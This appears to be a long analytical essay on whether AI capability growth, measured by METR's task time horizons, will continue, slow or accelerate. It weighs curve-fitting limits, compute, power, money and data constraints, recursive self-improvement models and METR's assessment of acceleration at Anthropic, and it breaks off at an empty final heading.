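Farmer and Lafond's results allow a rough estimate of the chance that the AI trend will slow. They found that faster-improving technologies are also less predictable. Their measure of unpredictability, K, is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement in logarithms. METR's time horizon grew about 3.6-fold a year from 2019, or 1.28 in natural logarithms, which implies a K of about 1. With seven years of data and the correction for runs, the expected growth over the next two years is 2.56 in natural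 logarithms, with a standard error of 1.9. This implies about a one in ten chance of no growth in two years, and about a one in four chance of growth at less than half the old pace. The second figure is close to the 22% chance that Lindy's Law gives for an end to the trend.

These odds could be too high or too low. The time horizon has stayed closer to its trend than a K of 1 would suggest, which makes a sudden stop less likely. But it has grown faster than anything in Farmer and Lafond's data, where even DNA sequencing became only 2.3 times cheaper a year. The estimate therefore applies their formula outside the range of cases they tested.

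Researchers chose technologies in ways that make stalls look rarer than they are. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of unbroken data, so a product that failed after five years could not appear. Lafond and colleagues took most of their records from published studies of falling costs and acknowledge a "strong sample bias". They also left out products whose production wasn't growing.

Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies, including nuclear power, because those 13 showed no significant improvement over the full record, which included the years to be forecast. This made the study more likely to exclude technologies that improved for a while and then became more expensive, along with their failed forecasts.

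Most of the records also measure cost, while METR measures ability. A technology can keep getting cheaper after its best performance has stopped improving. Transistors, for example, kept getting cheaper for years after clock speeds stalled, so a cost record would have shown no break in 2005. The cost records are therefore a better guide to how quickly today's AI will become cheaper to run than to how much more capable AI will become. Airspeed, clock speed and fusion's triple product are closer comparisons for capability. All three stalled, but they don't show how often technologies stall, because people remember them for stalling.

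The stalls are more useful for showing what to watch in AI, particularly demand and the quality of tests. Computing got past the limit it reached in 2005 because customers wanted more computing power and another way to provide it was already available. Supersonic flight had too few customers to pay for the next step. AI resembles computing in this respect because it currently has plenty of customers and investors. In work that nobody can grade reliably, AI may be more like drug research, where cheaper and faster experiments helped little because the tests were poor.

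## How well early data can tell the curves apart

The airspeed record rose fastest in the two decades before it stopped rising. Even a technology that follows a perfect S-curve shows little more sign of slowing beforehand, because the first part of a logistic curve is almost identical to an exponential. Measurements can separate the two only once the gap between them exceeds the measurement error, which happens late for AI time horizons.

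### The gap between the curves

Long before its inflection point, the logistic curve y = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))) nearly coincides with the exponential K·e^(k(t − t₀)). Dividing the first by the second gives

logistic / exponential = 1 / (1 + e^(k(t − t₀))) = 1 − y/K

The logistic curve is therefore lower than its matching exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. It is 10% lower at a tenth of the ceiling and 50% lower at the inflection point, which is half the ceiling.

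The table assumes an initial doubling time of four months. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months, with a range of 3.7 to 5.1. The last column shows how many models, all near that point on the curve, would have to be averaged to detect the gap.

| Share of the ceiling reached, and gap below the exponential | Months before the inflection point | Doubling time in months | Models needed |
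|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27 | 4.04 | 4,800 |
| 5% | 17 | 4.2 | 180 |
| 10% | 13 | 4.4 | 43 |
| 25% | 6 | 5.3 | 6 |
| 50% | 0 | 8 | 1 |

The number of models needed to tell the curves apart depends on how uncertain each estimate is. According to METR (2026), the range for a single time horizon often extends a factor of two in both directions. One model's result therefore can't rule out the exponential until the logistic curve has reached its inflection point. Some ranges are wider. *how to game the metr plot* quotes METR's original range for Claude Opus 4.5 as 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

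Pooling estimates for different models helps because their errors partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, the average of n independent estimates has an error √n times smaller than a single estimate. But even a year before the inflection point, at a tenth of the ceiling, detecting the gap between the curves would take estimates for 43 models. In January, METR had estimates for only 33, spread over seven years.

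The table is optimistic because it assumes that the forecaster knows the matching exponential. A real forecaster has to fit one to the same data, which can hide much of the slowdown. *Distinguishing logistic curves* plots the logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−x)) up to its inflection point against the exponential 0.51·e^(0.69x). The two never differ by more than 2% of the logistic curve's ceiling. The exponential grows about 30% more slowly than the logistic curve did at first, so on a logarithmic chart the mismatch appears in the oldest data. If the logistic curve initially doubles every four months, the fitted exponential is almost 90% too high two years before the inflection point. Data on old AI models therefore help to tell the curves apart, provided that the trend has not since changed for some other reason.

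The table also assumes that errors are independent. METR tests every model on the same tasks, so the models can share errors, and averaging more models can't remove a shared error. However, an error that changes all the human times by the same factor can't hide a slowdown, because it leaves the doubling time unchanged.

Errors that grow with task length are a bigger problem. METR suspects that it has overestimated the length of most of its longest tasks, because the highest values in a set of noisy estimates tend to be too high. One rough correction lowers the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%. A logistic curve at 30% of its ceiling is 30% below the matching exponential, so an overestimate of that size would completely hide the slowdown.

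### Why the ceiling is undetermined before the inflection point

Detecting a slowdown is easier than finding out where it will end. Since the gap g equals y/K, the ceiling is

K = y / g

Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 40 hours and a forecaster measures a gap of 10%, give or take 10 percentage points. The ceiling could then be anywhere from 200 hours upwards, or there could be no ceiling at all, which is what a gap of zero would mean. If the gap is 50% with the same margin of error, the ceiling must be between 67 and 100 hours.

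This calculation relies on the curve being logistic. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write the growth of a general sigmoid as

rate of change of y = k · H(y) · y

Here H is a braking factor that starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. On a logistic curve H = 1 − y/K, so the braking starts immediately, and three perfect measurements would determine the whole curve. But if H stays at 1 until y reaches half the ceiling and then falls in a straight line to 0, the curve is exactly exponential up to that halfway point, and even infinitely many perfect measurements before it could not determine K. Limits on electricity or training data could affect AI in this way, since they have no effect until developers run short.

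Sandberg and colleagues also simulated an epidemic and fitted logistic curves to it as it spread. The estimated inflection point kept moving later with the forecast date until the epidemic reached its real inflection point. Early estimates of a ceiling also tend to be about twice the current level. The sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data has both features. Its inflection point is eight months before they published, and its ceiling is not much above the result for the best model they included.

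Knowing something about the process should improve a forecaster's estimate. Sandberg and colleagues tested this 500 times, each time estimating the ceiling of a curve from five noisy points before its inflection. The true ceiling was 1, and the estimates averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. This is weaker support than it looks, because they had assumed in advance that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, so a method that learned nothing from the data would have averaged exactly 1.

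The most extensive tests of S-curve fits come from the forecaster Theodore Modis. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) reports some 35,000 fits to simulated data. In those fits, if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the error in the estimated ceiling is below 20% with 90% confidence. METR's estimates are much less accurate than the second condition requires. The first condition is even harder to apply, because a forecaster can't know that the data cover half the curve without knowing the ceiling.

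Fits to real data are also biased. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) warns that every fitting program flattens the curve as early and as low as its constraints allow, and that noisier data make this worse. Modis compensates by fitting the same data several times with different weights and keeping the highest ceiling, which usually comes from giving recent points more weight. A forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates made this way was still 18% too low ten years later, which Modis calls bad luck and within the expected error.

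*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) also found that measurements from the early and middle stages of logistic growth left an extremely wide range of possible ceilings. Cook (2025), in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, found that fitting a curve to points from before the inflection may fail altogether, and that a few points spread along the whole curve are better than many at one end. More frequent AI releases would therefore help show whether growth has slowed, but they would help much less in estimating a ceiling that is still far away.

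Modis recommends an S-curve only when there is a good reason to expect one, such as competition for a limited resource, or when the data already follow a large part of the curve. Neither is clearly true of the time horizon. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a ceiling estimated before the inflection point should usually be treated as a lower limit, which seems to be the most anyone can learn from such a fit.

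### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Testing curves on data they were not fitted to is a fairer way to choose between them. In April 2026, Epoch AI did this for four measures of capability.

| Measure | What it covers | Earliest forecast made from data up to | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks, back to March 2022 | June 2024 | Yes |
| METR's 50% time horizon, in logarithms | Mostly software tasks | January 2024 | Yes |
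| Combined maths index | Several mathematics benchmarks, from school competitions to research level | September 2024 | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Machine-learning tasks with five attempts and no outside tools | January 2025 | No |

Epoch AI fitted each of the eight curves to the data available at the earliest date and measured how far the curve's predictions were from all the later results. It then added one more data point and repeated the process. It had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead. It also tested whether leaving out single models, or blocks of a tenth of the data, changed which curve came first.

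The simplest candidate was a single straight line, which for the time horizon means exponential growth. The second was a line that could bend once, and the third used separate lines for reasoning models and all other models. The other five, including the exponential and the hyperbola, could get steeper but not flatter.

The two separate lines predicted best on the first three measures. Reasoning models started above the older trend and then improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained their models for such restricted conditions, but it also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which made any change of pace hard to detect.

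This is good evidence that progress sped up. It is much weaker evidence about what the curve will do next, because several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well as the separate lines, and Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. The separate lines imply that the time horizon will keep growing exponentially at its new pace, while the hyperbola implies that it will become infinite at some date. The separate lines also benefit from hindsight, since nobody forecasting in January 2024 would have known to draw one for reasoning models.

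None of the eight curves levels off, so the study could not test for a ceiling further ahead. Including a logistic curve might not have changed much. Six months after reaching a tenth of its ceiling, a logistic curve with a four-month doubling time is only about 15% below where exponential growth would have taken it. A slowdown that had already happened could have shown up as a flatter line after a bend or for reasoning models, but neither appeared.

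*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* tested four curves, including one with a ceiling, and also tried a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date, called a singularity. The estimate of that date stayed close to the author's initial assumption, so the data were as uninformative about a singularity as about a ceiling.

### How the choice of data changes the answer

Forecasts depend heavily on the starting date of the data. METR's doubling times ranged from 196 days, for all models since 2019, to 89 days, for models since 2024 on the larger task suite. If the best models had a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, the slower rate gives about 520 hours two years later, or three months of full-time work. The faster rate gives about 11,600 hours, or nearly six years. Both forecasts are exponential, but they differ by a factor of 22.

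Starting the fit later captures the current pace better but leaves fewer data. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 over the long run. These figures could reflect steady acceleration or a single change of pace. In a comment on the analysis of METR's trajectories, Korenblit fitted a line that bends once, in early 2024, and is much steeper afterwards. It fitted only slightly better than a straight line, so Korenblit treats the result as weak evidence for a bend.

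The choice of baseline can determine whether there seems to be a ceiling. On a logistic curve, the doubling time lengthens as the curve rises, and the initial doubling time divided by the present one equals 1 − y/K, where y is the present level and K is the ceiling. The doubling time reported in November was about 110 days. With a baseline of 89 days, the models would be at 19% of a ceiling of about 210 hours. With a baseline of 131 days, which METR estimated for models since 2023, growth has sped up and there is no sign of a ceiling. The new tasks make both comparisons too rough to deserve much confidence.

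Weighting matters for a similar reason. Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to values in minutes, so it mostly reflects the newest models. If every release counts equally, a busy quarter has more influence than a quiet one. Epoch AI therefore repeated its comparison with each day counted equally, and its main conclusions stayed the same.

The choice of models to chart can also change the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart with only the public models, only the Opus models and only the largest model of each period.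 The points fit quite well with a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before.

That alternative still includes acceleration, and 1.63 lies within METR's range. But a one-off jump from a bigger model would add nothing to future growth. Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

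The choice of tasks can change a single model's measured horizon by almost a factor of two. METR calculated that leaving out the tasks it had published would cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thinks the model was simply very good at a few of them. Judgement tasks do not yet have a numerical trend. Newsroom America reports that METR rated the newer models' evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two verbal grades show improvement but are compatible with any of the curves.

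### Plateaus predicted too early and growth predicted too long

Forecasters outside AI have often expected a trend to flatten long before it did. Astral Codex Ten cites the World Energy Outlook, which forecast in successive editions that the growth of solar installations would level off, even as installations kept climbing. The United Nations has repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would soon stabilise, and in many countries they kept falling. South Korea's birth rate may have stopped falling in 2025, but Chile's and Colombia's were still falling.

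Forecasters can underestimate a limit even when they know it exists. Oil is finite, and in 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Sandberg and colleagues compiled many later forecasts of an imminent peak, made while production kept rising. They also describe a July 2020 forecast of about 14 million total COVID-19 infections. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times higher.

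The opposite mistake, overestimating future growth, is less well known but not rare. A 2017 quantum computing forecast was based on the number of qubits doubling every 10 to 20 months, but the number on Google's superconducting chips doubled only once between 2019 and 2024. In Farmer and Lafond's tests on 53 technologies, which were not selected to make forecasts look bad, forecasts more than 11 years ahead were slightly too optimistic on average.

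In AI, *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, included a faster-than-exponential line on which the 80% time horizon reached four hours by the end of 2025. In August, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes, and a reader replied that this was strong evidence against the line. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was about 42 minutes. That is two and a half doublings short of four hours, or about ten months of progress at a four-month doubling time.

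Greenblatt also thought 50% horizons could plausibly reach eight hours by August 2025, when GPT-5's was a little over two. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months later, if METR's central estimate is right. These forecasts were off by months, but horizons have exceeded the plateau that Ge and colleagues fitted by a factor that keeps growing.

Naam objects instead that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap comes from comparing different kinds of task, and that part would exist even if the forecasters had extrapolated METR's trend perfectly.

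### The rule that a trend lasts about as long again

Someone who knows only a trend's age can still use Lindy's Law, which Astral Codex Ten recommends as the default. Its only assumption is that the observer has arrived at a random moment in the trend's life. If the trend is t years old and lasts T years in total, the share already past, t/T, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

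The trend will continue for at least another s years if T is at least t + s, which means that the share already passed is at most t/(t + s). The probability of this is

chance of lasting another s years = t / (t + s)

With t = 7 and s = 2 this is 7/9, which leaves the 22% chance that the AI trend ends within two years. Setting the formula to one half gives s = 7, so the median is seven more years. Astral Codex Ten writes that a trend continues for about as long again "on average", but the average under this formula is infinite, because a few trends last extremely long. The AI trend has a one in four chance of ending within two years and four months, and the same chance of lasting more than another 21 years.

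However, people usually ask about a trend once it has become impressive or alarming, rather than at a random moment, and that could easily be late in the trend. The starting date is also uncertain, and Epoch AI's results support counting from late 2024 rather than 2019.

A deeper problem is that the rule's answer depends on which quantity it is applied to. Sandberg and colleagues point out that treating a curve's present height, rather than its age, as a random share of the final total gives a median ceiling of twice the present level. With a four-month doubling time, exponential growth would reach that ceiling in four months. Applied to the trend's age, the rule allows seven more years of growth, or 21 doublings, which would multiply the time horizon by two million.

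Age is the better choice for AI. A sigmoid is near zero or near its ceiling most of the time, so someone who observes it at a random time is unlikely to find it halfway up. Sandberg and colleagues accept the rule as a rough way to estimate when the inflection point will come if the starting date is known, but they cite published criticism of it and advise caution. The rule's 22% is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about what drives AI progress, but anyone who knows how fast developers can add computing power, data and researchers should be able to improve on it.

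## Whether compute, data and research effort can keep growing

Over the past decade, developers have multiplied the compute in their largest training runs by about four each year. Genewein and colleagues think effective compute could keep growing at its recent pace until at least 2030, which would multiply it by another thousand. They consider it equally possible that today's methods will reach their limits by then.

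Each input has its own limit. The dates below are rough, and the one for money simply extends recent growth.

| Input | Recent growth per year | Nearest limit | When it may bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | 4 times | Electric power, then chips | About 2030 |
| Spending on AI hardware | 2.5 times | Revenue and investors' money | 2029–2031 |
| Human text needed for training | About 2 times | The stock of public text | About 2028 |
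| Efficiency of algorithms | 3 times or more | Researchers and compute for experiments | Unknown |

### Chips and training compute

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be possible by 2030, about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. If training compute grows fourfold a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, it reaches that size at the end of 2029. If it grows fivefold a year, it gets there a year earlier. Power was the tightest limit, followed by chip production, which was limited mainly by packaging and the supply of fast memory. The estimate is more than two years old, so it is a better guide to the order of the limits than to their exact dates.

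A slowdown in compute would slow AI more if algorithmic progress depends on compute too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* argues that the time horizon's growth must be proportional to the growth of compute. Both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and the paper's model assumes that better algorithms also require investment in compute. In this model, if compute grows only as fast as OpenAI projected, AI would reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than the trend implies.

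That is a very large delay. If the 50% horizon was 40 hours in November 2026 and the 80% horizon was a fifth of that, the 80% horizon has to double about 4.4 more times to reach a working month (about 167 hours), which would take 16 months at the latest pace. However, strict proportionality between progress and growth in training compute looks doubtful after 2026, because METR's study of Anthropic found that progress there had sped up without faster growth in training compute.

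### Power and sites

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a single data center site could draw 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. A large nuclear reactor supplies about one gigawatt, so the biggest sites would need as much electricity as several reactors produce.

Local opposition may limit data-centre construction before a shortage of generators does. On 3 November 2026, US voters decided 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to CNBC's count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

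These votes don't limit how much compute companies can build in total, because they can build in other towns or countries. But the votes can cause delays, which matter a lot when compute is growing this fast. If every new site opened a year late, developers would have a quarter of the compute they had planned for any given date.

### Money

Higher spending accounts for more than two thirds of the growth in total compute (on a logarithmic scale), and cheaper hardware accounts for the rest. Money is therefore the most important input, and its growth rate is the hardest to sustain. If the industry spent $500 billion a year on AI hardware and that amount grew 2.5 times each year, it would reach a tenth of US GDP in two years and all of it in four and a half.

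Revenue has so far grown even faster than spending. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share rose. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep up that pace once it earns most of the revenue.

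Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November shows third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, 12 times as much as a year before, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Revenue rose 47% from the previous quarter, down from 144% the quarter before. Growth of 47% a quarter is 4.7-fold a year, which is still faster than hardware spending has grown. Anthropic also made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

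The filing disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year, so the commitments equal 13 years of revenue. If revenue keeps growing 4.7-fold a year, it will add up to $895 billion in two years. If it only doubles each year, that will take three years and four months. Revenue also has to cover salaries and the cost of serving customers, so Anthropic needs either very fast growth or a lot of outside money. It planned to raise some of that money by selling shares to the public in November, and sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

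Commitments like these make a sudden halt in compute growth less likely over the next year or two, since the companies have already ordered the hardware. They also make a later halt more abrupt if revenue is lower than expected.

### Data

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens. They expected developers to be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

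A simple calculation gives a date inside that range. Under the usual rule for balancing a model's size against its training data, the data grows with the square root of compute. If compute grows fourfold each year, the text needed therefore doubles each year. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and doubling that every year reaches 300 trillion in 2028.

Developers can also train on text that models write. Text that nobody checks is of limited use, because the model could already produce it. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by having a program or a person grade each attempt, which adds information from outside the model. Genewein and colleagues think training on such self-generated experience, in simulations and in the real world, may overcome a shortage of text fairly smoothly.

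Problems that can be graded reliably then become the scarce resource. Open-ended work has few such problems, so a shortage of text would slow progress there more than elsewhere. The length of tasks that models can complete could keep doubling on tests like METR's, while models improved slowly at work they learn mostly by imitating people.

Better algorithms may also make the existing stock of data go further. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites research arguing that most algorithmic progress has let developers get more out of the same data. The paper still lists data among the possible bottlenecks, along with human labour and compute for training, for experiments and for running the models that do the research.

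### Research effort and the growth equation

Human researchers are the slowest input to expand. Companies can't hire or train them nearly as fast as they buy chips. But if AI systems can do the research, the supply of researchers grows with AI. People call this feedback recursive self-improvement.

The usual model is the equation from the opening section,

dA/dt = k·A^r

where A is the capability or efficiency of AI and r is the strength of the feedback. Growth is exponential when r equals 1 and explosive above that. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

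| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | First five doublings | Infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 11 years | Never |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 5.8 years | Never |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years | Never |
| 1.1 | 0.93 | 4.4 years | 15 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 2.8 years | 3.4 years |

For the next few years, how far r is from 1 matters more than whether it is above or below 1, although much of the debate is about the latter. The time needed for a 32-fold improvement differs by less than a year and a half between an r of 0.9 and an r of 1.1.

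Ord shows where r comes from in models based on the economics of innovation. They start from

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ its productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because twice as many researchers working at once get in each other's way and make less than twice the progress. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. If AI does all the research, L is the compute available for it multiplied by A, the efficiency with which AI uses that compute. Substituting this for L, with compute held fixed, gives

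r = 1 + λ − β

So growth explodes if λ is larger than β, which means that the extra researchers outweigh the growing difficulty of the research.

### Forethought's estimate

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. Its test compares the past growth rates of software efficiency and research effort. In the innovation model, steady exponential growth requires λ times the growth rate of effort to equal β times the growth rate of efficiency. If efficiency has grown faster than effort, λ must be larger than β.

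Forethought estimates efficiency growth mainly from language models. The compute needed to train them to a fixed standard halved about every 8 months. The cost of running them halved every 3.6 months, though part of that drop came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought chooses a figure in between, six months, for both training and running. It concludes that efficiency has probably grown faster than the number of human researchers, its measure of research effort, which would put r above 1.

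That choice of measure affects the answer. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and that compute has grown much faster than the number of researchers. Suppose the number of researchers grows 1.5-fold a year, compute for experiments grows fourfold, and efficiency also grows fourfold, as a six-month doubling time implies. If only the researchers count as effort, λ/β is 3.4, far above the threshold of 1 at which growth starts to accelerate. Now suppose that labour contributes 55% of research effort and experiments 45%. λ/β falls to 1.6. If compute is fixed, AI can expand only the labour part, which reduces the ratio to 0.55 × 1.6, or about 0.9, so progress slows slightly with each doubling.

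These inputs are only illustrative, and slower growth in the number of researchers would push the result back above 1. Forethought discusses the shortage of compute for experiments and argues that better algorithms let experiments use less of it. But better algorithms also had this effect in the past, so the historical rate of progress already includes much of the benefit. Gundlach and colleagues found that most measured efficiency gains depend on growing compute, which is another reason to doubt progress on fixed hardware.

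### Whether today's feedback is strong enough

Forethought's scenario begins once AI can do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead try to measure the feedback that exists now. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning one that continues without more people or compute, is

direct effect of A on new ideas + (effect of capability on research × effect of A on capability) > 1

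Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. The sum plays the same role as r. The product in brackets is the AI feedback loop, so a small elasticity anywhere in it weakens the whole loop.

In their calibration, the condition holds if each extra ECI point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on the speed-ups that AI engineers report. At that rate, a model 10 points better would make research 2.4 times as productive, but a self-sustaining acceleration requires research to become four times as productive. They call the calculation rough and say the 9% has been rising.

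In a note on the paper, two METR authors list ways an acceleration could fizzle out, such as AI gaining skills that help with AI research but nothing else (METR, 2026). They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Naam (2026) uses the same model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* but estimates a much wider gap. Naam argues that, on the best current data, the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam expects AI to keep improving very fast by the standards of other technologies, but only with exponentially growing resources, because research gets harder as it advances. Better AI may be needed just to maintain the present pace. Lambert (2026) had also argued in March, in *Lossy self-improvement*, that self-improvement was real but would not lead to a fast takeoff.

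Both estimates put the loop below the threshold in September 2026, but Cunningham and colleagues find it a little too weak, while Naam finds it 5 to 10 times too weak. The difference comes largely from the data. Cunningham and colleagues rely on what engineers say about their own productivity, which people easily overestimate. Naam gives weight to OpenAI's records of its internal work, where time horizons are far shorter than on METR's tasks. Naam also argued that there was no sign of a runaway acceleration, but that claim became harder to defend within six weeks.

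### METR's study of Anthropic

METR sent staff to Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026 to assess the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

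METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had become roughly twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible. The published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores have since risen 1.9 times as fast as in that period.

| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
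| 95% confidence interval | 1.5–2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR says the drop to 1.4 may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Mowshowitz reports that including recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and argues that a single jump at the Mythos models then no longer explains the data.

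METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration in AI progress. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to prevent further acceleration over the next year.

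Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain about it. The finding still deserves weight because it went against expectations. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### How much faster the researchers must be working

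Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from both training compute and algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has increased, labour must rise by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. Because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, the increase in labour needed by now is perhaps tenfold.

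Anthropic's staff say informally that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a smaller gain from a controlled experiment in which participants used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment compared two models on a single task with a clear score, so it neither confirms nor contradicts a tenfold gain over working without AI.

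A tenfold gain could mean that the feedback loop has reached the threshold. At the November doubling time of 3.6 months, and with 5 ECI points for each doubling of the time horizon, models gain about 17 points a year. If AI made researchers ten times as productive over 17 points, each point raised productivity by about 15%, which is the threshold Cunningham and colleagues give. If the gain built up over 27 points, each point raised it by about 9%, which is their estimate of the present value. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart because Anthropic hasn't published enough to show when the productivity gains arrived.

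The second of Cotra's steps is also open to dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong reason to buy more compute to test them. This compute is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out as an explanation. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

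Tripling software progress through labour alone requires about 7.4 times as much labour. If research compute grows at the same rate as labour, both need only triple. After correcting for this growth in compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

The correction assumes that Anthropic increased its research compute, as it had reason to do. Public figures don't show how much that compute grew, but the assumption is consistent with the company's heavy spending on computing. The correction matters for forecasting because an acceleration that depends on buying more compute for experiments can be slowed by limits on money, chips and power, unlike one that comes from AI labour alone.

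### The AI Futures Project's new forecast

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts five days after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that the use of AI is making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speedup by November at less than 4%.

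They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. They define this as AI good enough that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the group who expected it soonest, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

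Their methods give different dates. Extrapolating AI's judgement about which research to pursue in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Fitting an exponential to staff-reported productivity gains gives mid-2028. When they keep only the runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, the median is February 2027. The median moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May.

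Several of the methods that agree on 2027 start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. If the true acceleration due to AI is 1.3, most of the dates move back together. The group says METR's report influenced it more than any other source, so its forecast largely restates that report and can't independently support it.

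### Whether AI can invent a training method

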